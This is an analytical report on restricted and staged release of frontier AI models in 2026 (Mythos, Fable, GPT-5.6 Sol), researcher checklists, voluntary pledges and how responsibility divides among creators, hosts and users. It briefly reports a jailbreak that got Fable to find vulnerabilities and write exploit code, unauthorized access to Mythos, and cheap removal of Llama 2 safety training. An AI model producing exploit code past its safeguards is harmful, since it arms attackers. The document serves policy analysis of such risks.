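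Some outside evidence suggested that the model was as capable as Anthropic said. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Anthropic itself had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The software developer Simon Willison accepted the company's reasoning on the day of the announcement in his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

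A handful of people in a private Discord chat gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day it was announced, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. More than two weeks later, the group was still using the model, though not for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, said that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

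Lindner's point is the same as the arithmetic of gating, but this leak ended differently from LLaMA's. The intruders had gained access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could shut them out. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, records the company's report that it had revoked their access.

Anthropic expanded the restricted release on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join once they met its security requirements. The company sought organisations whose software was so widely used that an attack on it could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It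 said the expansion was urgent because it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

Anthropic set a different condition for public release. It said on 2 June that it needed safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to stop defenders, and that as far as it knew no developer had them yet. One week later it released Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released that day to a small group of partners with fewer safeguards. The public release was partly consistent with the earlier statement, because Anthropic considered Fable's safeguards strong but knew they would block many harmless requests. It had therefore met the condition of strength but not precision.

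Anthropic has continued to offer two versions. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use, while the public gets Fable 5.2, which has safeguards. The safeguards lowered Fable's score only slightly on one test of scientific research, where it scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. By December 2026, eight months after the first announcement, Anthropic had still not opened the less restricted version to the public.

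### The June executive order

President Donald Trump signed an order on AI security on the day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for vetting the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners.

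As worded, this review comes before even a limited release such as Glasswing, and officials help decide who gets access first. News reports generally described it as a review before public release. According to Tom's Hardware, a May draft had set the period at 90 days.

The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. On paper, a developer could therefore decline to take part and publish on its own schedule, although within the month two developers had reason to doubt that they could.

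### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department used export controls, a separate power, against Anthropic on 12 June, and the company switched off both models for all users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern came from a jailbreak of Fable 5.

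The company later confirmed that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

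Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief of Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the facts supported the government's action. He added that if the administration wanted the United States to beat China in AI, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do".

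Stamos's argument from marginal risk is convincing for the reported jailbreak, because switching off Fable could not take away an ability that people could get from Kimi. It is weaker as a defence of Fable in general, because behind its safeguards Fable has the abilities of Mythos, which other public models lacked. A harmless jailbreak shows that the safeguards have a gap, and officials could reasonably worry that someone would find a bigger one. Anthropic itself said openly when it released Fable that it expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a range of dangerous abilities, but testers had spent thousands of hours without finding one. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything.

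Officials said little publicly about their reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. David Sacks, co-leader of Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm. He said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks conceded that the warning had some truth to it.

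The government unexpectedly restored the more dangerous of the two models first. Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, reported that on 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a limited set of American organisations, while Fable stayed blocked. This was probably because the government could check a short list of known users, whereas Fable was open to anyone.

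Fable returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, government testers who examined the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic thought the technique was not dangerous, and the classifier made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

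Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a developer or government should act. Anthropic proposed to score each one on four questions:

- How much more can the user do than with existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does the technique work?
- How much effort does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find the technique?

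According to Anthropic, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first two. The company began drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, while Fable was still offline, and offered it to about 20 unnamed customers. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, was starting with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". News reports went further, saying the administration had approved the customers.

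OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not reach the company's own risk threshold. It still saw reasons for caution, because the model was a large step up in ability and people might combine it with other tools in unforeseen ways. These reasons would support a phased release under any government. But they were not decisive, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch and called the change "bad news". OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

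The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began opening the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

| Model | First access | What widened it | Time taken | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations from 7 April | New partners had to meet security requirements | Eight weeks to add about 150 organisations | Anthropic |
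| Fable 5 | The public from 9 June; nobody from 12 June | New safeguards and the end of export controls | 19 days to return | US government |
| Mythos 5 | A few partners from 9 June; nobody from 12 June | Approval for some American organisations | Two weeks to return in part | US government |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers from 26 June | Government approval | 13 days to reach the public | OpenAI, at the government's request |

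The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this vetting was voluntary in name only. The think tank, which is hostile to the administration, reasons that no company would refuse a request two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's product. It has no direct evidence that OpenAI was threatened, but Altman's message shows that the request changed the company's plans. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, made a related complaint, quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026): "No law. No process. No oversight."

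The process became more formal but no more transparent. Fortune (2026) reported on 4 August that technology companies had met in Washington to review a draft of the framework. The White House planned to share the details only with companies that might take part, so outsiders could not check whether the framework treated developers alike. The think tank and Anthropic both said that the government should be able to block a dangerous release under a law with a clear and open procedure.

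On 30 September, Google said it would withhold its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now over safety concerns, and released it only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In less than six months, all three leading American developers had released a top model to a limited group before releasing it to the public.

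### Withholding a method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further by withholding details of what their models had discovered. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, did not name the affected algorithms and kept the methods of attack secret. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

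The decision resembles the usual practice for software flaws, in which a researcher tells those who can fix the problem before telling everyone else. It differs in that most people who depend on the affected cryptography do not know whether they are exposed. They can still protect themselves without knowing the attack, by moving to the newer standards. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that British officials considered the discovery new and valid, which gives outsiders some confirmation that the danger is real.

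Secrecy may not last long in this case. If two companies found such weaknesses independently, a third could too, and it might not announce them.

### Staging the release of weights

Staged access is now common for models that companies run themselves. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends controls for developers including structured access and staged release. Open weights are harder to release in stages because the developer cannot undo the final step, whatever it learns afterwards.

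Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. A cautious developer could begin with its own tests, including fine-tuning the model for harm, then offer hosted access, then give the weights to a few researchers, and finally publish them. From hosted access, the developer can learn what people want to do with the model, but little about what they could do after stripping out its safeguards. Researchers with the weights can study that directly, though the weights could leak.

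*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes basing access on users' needs. Students and teachers rarely need the strongest model, so small models for learning could be released with open weights and used anonymously. Researchers and businesses would have to register to use more capable models, with stricter conditions as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the strongest models, and only through an interface.

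An independent body would assign each model to a tier based on its capability, autonomy, intended field, and purpose and safety record. The highest tier on any of these measures would determine the model's overall tier. A developer therefore could not get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational, and a modest model that can act for long periods without supervision would move to a higher tier.

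Bramble would belong at least to the middle tier, because its creators offer it for research. For that tier, Toh and Jain allow either open or gated weights, and list monitoring and revocation among the controls for gated models. By their own account of open weights, those controls work for a hosted Bramble but not for a downloaded one. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200, so tests of an original model are weak evidence of how modified versions will behave. A model trained to be abusive may have no safety training to remove.

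A developer's staging plan does not bind its competitors, as the Brown graduates showed when they published their copy of GPT-2. Staging therefore gives others time to prepare, and its value depends on whether they use it. Mozilla used that time to repair Firefox, but it is much less clear what the targets of automated harassment could do with six months' warning about Bramble.

### Who gets in, who can check, and who profits

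Restricted release favours organisations that already have access. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, but about 200 organisations had Mythos after the expansion. Lindner expected AI-driven attacks to hurt smaller companies most because they struggle to keep up. In Anthropic's defence, a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, including firms that never use Mythos, though it does not fix flaws in software that a small company wrote itself.

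Unequal access becomes a political problem when officials help choose the users. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee access to a restricted model before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. No such case has come to light, but a secret framework would make one hard to detect.

Restrictions also reduce outside scrutiny. Stamos could dispute the case against Fable because there was a specific finding to examine and comparable models were public. Few people could have checked Anthropic's claims about Mythos in April, because Anthropic had chosen everyone with authorised access. Anthropic has since named safety testers among the groups it wants to add, and it invited researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable through a public programme. These steps help, but a developer that selects its own examiners can leave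 out hostile ones. Creators of small models rarely have any examiners, so if the Bramble group kept its weights private, it would need to seek out critics.

Caution can also be good for business. Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and Lindner was unsure how much of the danger was real. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises the model's power, and keeping the weights private protects the company's income. OpenAI had faced the same suspicion over GPT-2 and later sold access to GPT-3 through an API.

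Outsiders can check whether anyone else has confirmed the danger and whether the company has said what would end the restriction, even though they cannot see its motives. Anthropic did fairly well on both counts. Mozilla's results supported its claim of danger, and Anthropic stated a condition for general release, although it alone judged when it had met that condition. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had a plausible fear of impersonation when they withheld their voice models, but two years after announcing Voice Engine, OpenAI had set no public test that the model must pass.

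## Written norms for researchers and companies, and whether they are kept

Outsiders can hold a developer to a condition for release only if someone has written it down. Academic conferences have written conditions for researchers who want to publish a paper, and governments, charities and industry groups have drawn up guidance and pledges for companies. Most of these rules require people to describe their precautions. Few specify when a developer should keep a model private, and even fewer assign anyone to check compliance.

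### The safeguards question at NeurIPS

NeurIPS is one of the largest machine learning conferences, and publishing there matters a lot to a researcher's career. In 2020 the organisers required authors to write a statement on the broader impact of their work. NeurIPS (2021) built on those statements with a checklist that prompts authors to consider, for example, whether people could use their work for disinformation or surveillance. The organisers reject papers that lack the checklist before they reach reviewers.

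*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reproduces a form on which authors must say whether their paper describes "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release of data or models" with a high risk of misuse. The form gives language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples.

Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and can add a sentence or two of justification. NeurIPS explains in its guidelines that a safeguard could be restricted access or a requirement that users follow certain guidelines. This standard is low enough that, on a literal reading, v2ray's half-joking terms for GPT4chan 24B would meet it. The organisers acknowledge that effective safeguards are hard to provide and ask for a good-faith effort.

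Answering "no" or "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection. This is sensible, because authors would have a strong motive to answer "yes" if "no" led to rejection. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to generally reward authors for being open about the possible harms of their work. Under this policy, however, a team can release a dangerous model without safeguards, admit it on the form and face no penalty unless a reviewer raises the matter separately.

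"N/A" is ambiguous too, because under the guidelines it can mean either that the question does not apply or that the information is not available. A team that released no risky model and a team that has no idea how people might misuse its model could both write "N/A". *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* uses it in the first sense, explaining that its team released no new model or scraped dataset.

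*ChartCards* (2025), which presents a system for generating descriptions of charts, answered "no", explaining that its data and models were already publicly available and that it saw no risk of serious misuse. That is believable for charts, but Kilcher defended GPT-4chan with a longer version of the same argument, and a reviewer who read this answer about a hate speech model would have to work out whether it was true.

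The NeurIPS organisers also want other researchers to be able to reproduce results, which favours release. If a paper's main contribution is a new model, they expect the team either to provide some access to it or to explain how to rebuild it, for instance by sharing the training data. Access can be limited to registered users, so the Bramble group could satisfy both rules by sharing its model with approved researchers. It could also meet the reproducibility rule by publishing the abusive posts and the training script instead, but that would be little safer than releasing the weights. The safeguards question covers data as well as models, so an alert reviewer would have grounds to object.

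### What authors write on their checklists

The best evidence on how seriously researchers take such forms comes from EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language technology, run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). ACL Rolling Review, the association's peer review service, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. In 2025 EMNLP published the completed checklists for accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, used a language model to extract 73,922 answers from 3,214 of them. They checked the extracted answers for 71 checklists against the originals by hand and found only three errors.

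One question is whether the paper discusses any potential risks of the work. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors on the main track dismissed this question. Their analysis of written explanations includes only 223 "no" answers to it, from 1,809 papers, so most of the 53% probably answered "N/A". Some of those authors were surely right, because some work, such as a slightly faster way to split sentences into words, has few risks to discuss.

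Authors who answer "no" are supposed to say why, but 17.1% of those who said they had not discussed risks left the space blank, compared with only 3.1% of those who said they had not disclosed their use of AI assistants. Across all questions, Jinnath and Zhao judged 44.9% of the explanations for "no" inadequate because they were empty or had ten words or fewer. Word count is a crude measure, since "We release no models or data" is a complete answer in six words.

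Contradictory answers are harder to excuse. In 281 main-track papers (15.5%), authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to one that depended on it. For example, an author might say that the team had neither used nor created any data or software, and then that it had documented its data and software. A reviewer who compared the two answers would quickly notice the contradiction, which suggests that few reviewers compared them.

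A "yes" is not very reliable either. Authors have to name the section of the paper that supports it, and some pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings. Jinnath and Zhao also cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, which found that papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. That may be because careful researchers write better papers, but an author could easily conclude that answering "yes" improves the chance of acceptance. Some authors in that study gave the same answer to every question.

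Jinnath and Zhao studied only what researchers wrote, so their figures don't show how many risky models were released without safeguards. They recommend that the form block contradictory answers and reject blank explanations, and that reviewers check the question on risks much more closely. The first two changes would take little effort but would only make the forms tidier. Closer review could change what people release, but it would take reviewers' time.

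### Ethics review and university boards

NeurIPS has a second, stronger set of rules in its code of ethics. It refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal and prohibits the circulation of work that facilitates illegal activity. The rule on abuse is milder: researchers should say whether someone could use their approach to promote hate speech or harassment. The code also repeats that high-risk models should come with safeguards, such as making users accept a code of conduct before they get access.

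A reviewer who suspects a breach can flag the paper for a committee of ethics reviewers, whose comments the authors can see and answer. The ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the conference's program chairs can, even if the science is good. The organisers can also investigate after publication. According to NeurIPS, the penalties may include revoking the paper's published status, informing the researchers' employers and passing their names to other conferences.

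These penalties would hurt anyone who wants an academic career, but they come late. NeurIPS lets authors post their papers online before review, and a team can upload its model's weights the same day. By the time an ethics reviewer reads the paper, other people may have had copies of the model for months, and revoking the publication would not remove those copies.

University ethics boards can act earlier because they review a study before it starts, but their task is to protect the people who take part in research. NeurIPS likewise asks about board approval only for studies with human subjects. A team that fine-tunes a model on public posts and uploads the weights has usually had no contact with anyone who could count as a participant. Under American federal rules, boards weighing a study's risks are even told to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained.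 If the Bramble group interviewed forum moderators for its project, a board would examine how the group treated the moderators but would have no reason to ask what happens to the weights.

The code would cover Kilcher's bots much better than his upload. NeurIPS requires researchers to follow their institution's review process when a technical system interacts directly with human participants. Researchers with no formal process, like Kilcher, who worked alone, can use an informal equivalent such as review by peers. A paper on whether 4chan users could spot the bots would fall under this rule today. But Kilcher had dropped his plan for such a paper, so a rule like this would not have applied to him.

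Stanford has tried a broader kind of review, in which researchers applying for certain internal grants had to explain how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. They received the money only after a panel had considered their answers, which gave the panel some influence before any model existed. Liang and colleagues cited the scheme in 2022 as a precedent for the review board they proposed for access to large models.

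### The review board that Liang and colleagues proposed

In the blog post that divided release into four questions, Liang and colleagues argued that developers should not each settle their release policy alone. A single developer that released something dangerous could harm everyone, and developers who worked separately would keep rediscovering the same problems. The board would work in five steps:

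1. A developer announces which models are available and what research on them it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, stating the goals, the kind of access needed and a plan for managing the risks.
3. At least three members of the board, one of them from the developer, review the proposal and discuss it, if necessary with the researcher.
4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal, and the developer makes the final decision.
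5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

The board was supposed to give developers advice and outside help, and they would no longer be solely responsible for setting standards. Researchers would have one place to apply for access, so access would no longer depend on whom they knew. Liang and colleagues thought the board would need members from universities, companies and civil society, because the public would distrust a board dominated by developers and one without any developers might achieve little.

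The proposed board would decide case by case, for one researcher, one purpose and one form of access at a time, rather than apply a general rule about which models are safe to share. Norms would develop from its decisions, much as judges develop law from precedents. This suits a field that disagrees about principles, because people who cannot agree on whether hate speech models should be public may still agree that a particular group building a harassment filter should have access to such a model for a year.

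The developer's final say was probably necessary, because few companies would let outsiders give away their most valuable property. Liang and colleagues added a modest check by making it visible to others when the developer went against the board's recommendation. They also expected discussion to sometimes change the developer's mind.

The board's larger weakness is that it would handle only requests for access to models that developers had already chosen to restrict. A developer who wanted to publish the weights for everyone would not have to go through it. Kilcher released GPT-4chan less than three weeks after the proposal appeared, and the board would have had no part in that decision even if it had existed.

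It might also have struggled with the workload. Meta said in 2023 that it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA model. Assigning three reviewers to each would have meant more than 300,000 reviews, although having to write a proposal would have discouraged many applicants.

Developers did not use such a board for the best-known restricted releases that followed. Meta judged the applications for LLaMA itself, and Anthropic chose the first partners for Mythos. The outsiders who gained influence over early access to American models in 2026 were government officials. Liang and colleagues wanted discussions to be transparent by default, but the officials' discussions were much less open than that.

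### Guidance and pledges for developers

Companies have more written norms to follow than researchers do, and most of them are voluntary. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, sorts models into three types by capability and releases into four types: open access, restricted access through an interface, closed development and research release. A developer selects a model type and a release type on a website and gets a list of practices, divided into a suggested minimum and recommended extras.

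For a specialised model with open weights, such as a music generator, the minimum includes deciding in advance when not to release a model, testing for foreseeable misuse, publishing a list of "key ingredients" such as the approach to training data, and, where it makes sense, building in safety features that users cannot easily remove. The extras include a licence that prohibits harmful uses. After release, Partnership on AI suggests following user reports on public forums and, if necessary, ending support for the model. A restricted release, by contrast, lets the developer limit access and monitor use.

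One of the recommended extras is to test before release whether further training can defeat the safety features. Making this test optional is reasonable for a music generator, but it should be part of the minimum for an open-weight language model, because fine-tuning quickly defeats most such safeguards.

Barrett and colleagues, whose guidance is mainly for developers of the largest models, focus more on the decision itself. They want developers to update their risk assessment whenever they decide whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment. They also ask developers to record which precautions they considered and why they chose the ones they did, and to publish much of this record. An outsider could then at least see whether a company had thought about withholding a model. They repeat a recommendation from the US standards agency NIST that developers stop development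 and deployment when a risk is unacceptable, until they can manage it.

Pledges differ from guidance because a named company has publicly accepted them.

| Pledge | Who made it | What the company promises at release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | To have insiders and outsiders test the model for dangers, and to report its abilities, limits and safety tests | Nobody was appointed |
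| Frontier safety frameworks, mostly since 2023 | Individual developers | To compare the model with risk thresholds and add safeguards or hold it back | Mainly the company itself |
| Child-safety principles, 2024 | Developers and hosts | To release models after evaluating them for child safety | The company reports its own progress |

None of these pledges carried a penalty for breaking it. The White House commitments were also narrow in scope. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 promised to apply them only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model then released. The eight that joined in September promised to apply them to models more powerful than their own most advanced one. Neither version would have required a company to apply the commitments to a small model trained on abusive posts.

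The signatories also promised to protect unreleased weights from thieves and careless employees, but this commitment leaves each company free to publish its weights whenever it likes.

Safety frameworks come closer to a rule about release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. OpenAI followed its own framework when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to test how harmful it could become before publishing the weights. But each company writes its own thresholds and can change them, and several allow themselves to relax their safeguards if a competitor does. The frameworks also concentrate on catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so a model that only produced racist abuse would pass.

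In April 2024, Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology, announced a set of child-safety principles for AI companies. The first signatories included the developers Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, as well as Civitai, which hosts models. They agreed to keep abuse material out of their training data, evaluate models for child safety before release and maintain protections afterwards. Hosts also agreed to assess the models they offered.

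These promises are more specific than most, and they match the one rule about training data that hardly anyone disputes. But the companies agreed to publish updates on their own progress, so the main evidence of whether a company keeps its promises comes from that company. The principles also protect only children, so Civitai did not break them by hosting models that people used to make sexual images of adults without consent.

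### How the White House signatories scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested whether 16 companies had kept the 2023 pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 items, each taken word for word from the text, and gave a company one point for each item that its own public documents showed it had met. Leaks and news reports did not count, nor did anything published after 31 December 2024.

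Two researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The results therefore depend a fair amount on judgement, which the team attributes largely to the vague wording of the commitments. One commitment, for example, is simply to protect children. Meta got that point for working with Thorn and a national centre for missing children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child exploitation.

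The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest with 13.3%. The companies did best in areas where disclosure was also good for business.

| Item | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
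| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

Every company described its model's abilities, which it would have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk on the list, which is the promise that matters most just before a release.

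The average score for protecting weights was only about 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the average could not be that high with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds.) A company that scored zero may still protect its weights and have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. The commitment also doesn't suit every signatory, since some mostly do not develop models. Still, Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had disclosed something under each item, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

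Some high scores are equally misleading. The average for marking AI-generated sound and pictures was 92.2%, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. Among the eight companies that did make them, the average was 83.9%.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average (69.0%) than those that signed in September (44.6%), although both groups had had more than 15 months to produce evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If so, its high scores are weak evidence that the pledge changed anything. Measuring the pledge's effect would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed, but the White House set up no system to collect that information or to monitor the companies afterwards.

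Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state exactly what would count as keeping them, assign duties according to a company's role and require a public report, for instance after six months. They note that a 2024 set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse already did some of this.

Weak pledges can be defended as a first step. People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* valued the speed and flexibility of such pledges, and thought they let policymakers see how possible rules work in practice. That defence depends on someone eventually turning the pledges into rules.

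### Pledges that became duties

The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of the most powerful models to do a good part of what companies had promised the White House. They must test their models for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to document them, with some exemptions for open-weight models. An official code of practice explains how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's duties still apply to companies that did not sign.

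California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes safety frameworks mandatory for the largest developers. They must publish a framework, follow it and report their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A company that ignores its own framework therefore risks a fine as well as damage to its reputation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Neither law requires developers to get permission before a release, and both address catastrophic risks, so they change nothing for models trained on toxic data.

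### Creators outside the rules

Most of these rules did not exist when Kilcher released GPT-4chan. Nearly all of them would still not apply to someone who repeated the project alone today with the same base model.

| Rule | Why it would not apply |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist and code of ethics | The creator submits no paper |
| University ethics board | The creator has no university |
| Partnership on AI's advice on research releases | It excludes small individual projects |
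| White House commitments | The creator has not signed, and the model is too weak to be covered |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | The fine-tuning is too small |

Partnership on AI counts fine-tuned versions of existing models as research releases, but deliberately excludes small-scale projects by individuals (third row). Its guidance is for organisations, and a hobbyist could hardly assemble the review teams it recommends. An individual creator could still follow the advice for open access, but would not be expected to.

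Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning on forum posts normally takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold spares thousands of harmless projects from paperwork, but it also excludes modifications that make a model abusive, because these need very little computing power.

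Large developers can stay outside voluntary pledges too. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments were based in North America or Britain, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot was among them. But a government can reach a company of that size through its customers, employees and offices more easily than it can reach someone like v2ray, who is known only by a username.

Independent creators can be careful. frzr-labs voluntarily set terms for Yotsuba that are stricter than anything on the NeurIPS form. The creators of the Assistant_Pepe models chose differently, without breaking any rule described here. All of them had to upload their files to Hugging Face, so a safeguards question on the upload page would reach people who will never write a conference paper. It would only help if someone at Hugging Face read the answers.

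## How responsibility is divided between creator, host and distributor

A creator can act wrongly without breaking any written rule, and so can the platform that hosts the model or a company that sells access to it. People disagree about how responsible each should be held, partly because they use "responsible" in several senses.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the Bramble group uploads its model's weights to Hugging Face, a company sells access to the model, and a customer uses it to send a town councillor 400 threatening messages.

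The group, Hugging Face, the company and the customer all helped cause the harm. So did the developer of the base model and the forum users whose posts Bramble learned from. Causing a harm is a weak test of responsibility by itself, because it includes people who could not have known what would follow.

*Blame* also requires a fault, such as malice or carelessness. The customer is clearly to blame, and the group may be too if it ignored an obvious risk. A *duty to prevent* harm concerns future harm and doesn't require an earlier fault. Once the councillor reports the messages, the company should close the customer's account even if it had done nothing wrong until then.

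*Legal liability* means that a court can punish someone or order them to pay or stop, and it depends on existing law. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported in July 2025 that sharing non-consensual sexual images was illegal in both the United States and Britain, but that neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools that make them. Someone who published such a tool could therefore be to blame without being legally liable.

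If the group, the host and the company could each have prevented the threats alone, each had a full duty to do so, and none can reduce that duty by pointing to the others. Damages are different, because a court has one sum to divide among them.

### What increases a party's share

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. It focuses on organisations that use AI systems built by others. They would remain the main responsible party, but may not know the risks of the systems they use. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential or be unaware of a risk it created. Some risks also appear only when one supplier's technology interacts with another's.

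For a released model, five grounds matter most:

- **Foresight:** could the party have expected this kind of harm? The Bramble group knows that its model writes convincing abuse.
- **Control:** could it have prevented the harm or made it harder? Hugging Face could have refused the upload.
- **Intent:** did it want the harm, or advertise the model for it? Only the customer wanted the councillor threatened.
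- **Benefit:** did it gain? The company earned money from every message.
- **Ability to reverse:** can it stop the harm now? The company can close the account, but the group cannot recall the weights.

These grounds can assign responsibility to different parties, and there is no agreed formula for combining them. Intent matters most for blame, while control and the ability to reverse matter most for the duty to prevent. Benefit is the weakest ground alone, but it supports asking a company to spend some of its income on precautions.

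The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers consider how a system is released when they allocate responsibility for its harms. If the Bramble group runs the model on its own server, its duties last as long as the server is on. If it publishes the weights, it must take almost all of its precautions before the upload.

### The claim that only the user answers

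One defender of GPT-4chan compared it to a knife. A fuller version of the argument is that the user alone should answer for a harmful use, because the user chooses it. A model does nothing until somebody types a request, the same model can write abuse or help detect it, and its creator cannot foresee or supervise every use.

This is a good argument for work far removed from any particular use. EleutherAI made GPT-J as a general language model, and few people would blame the group for Kilcher's bots. If developers had to answer for everything strangers did with general tools, hardly anyone could publish them.

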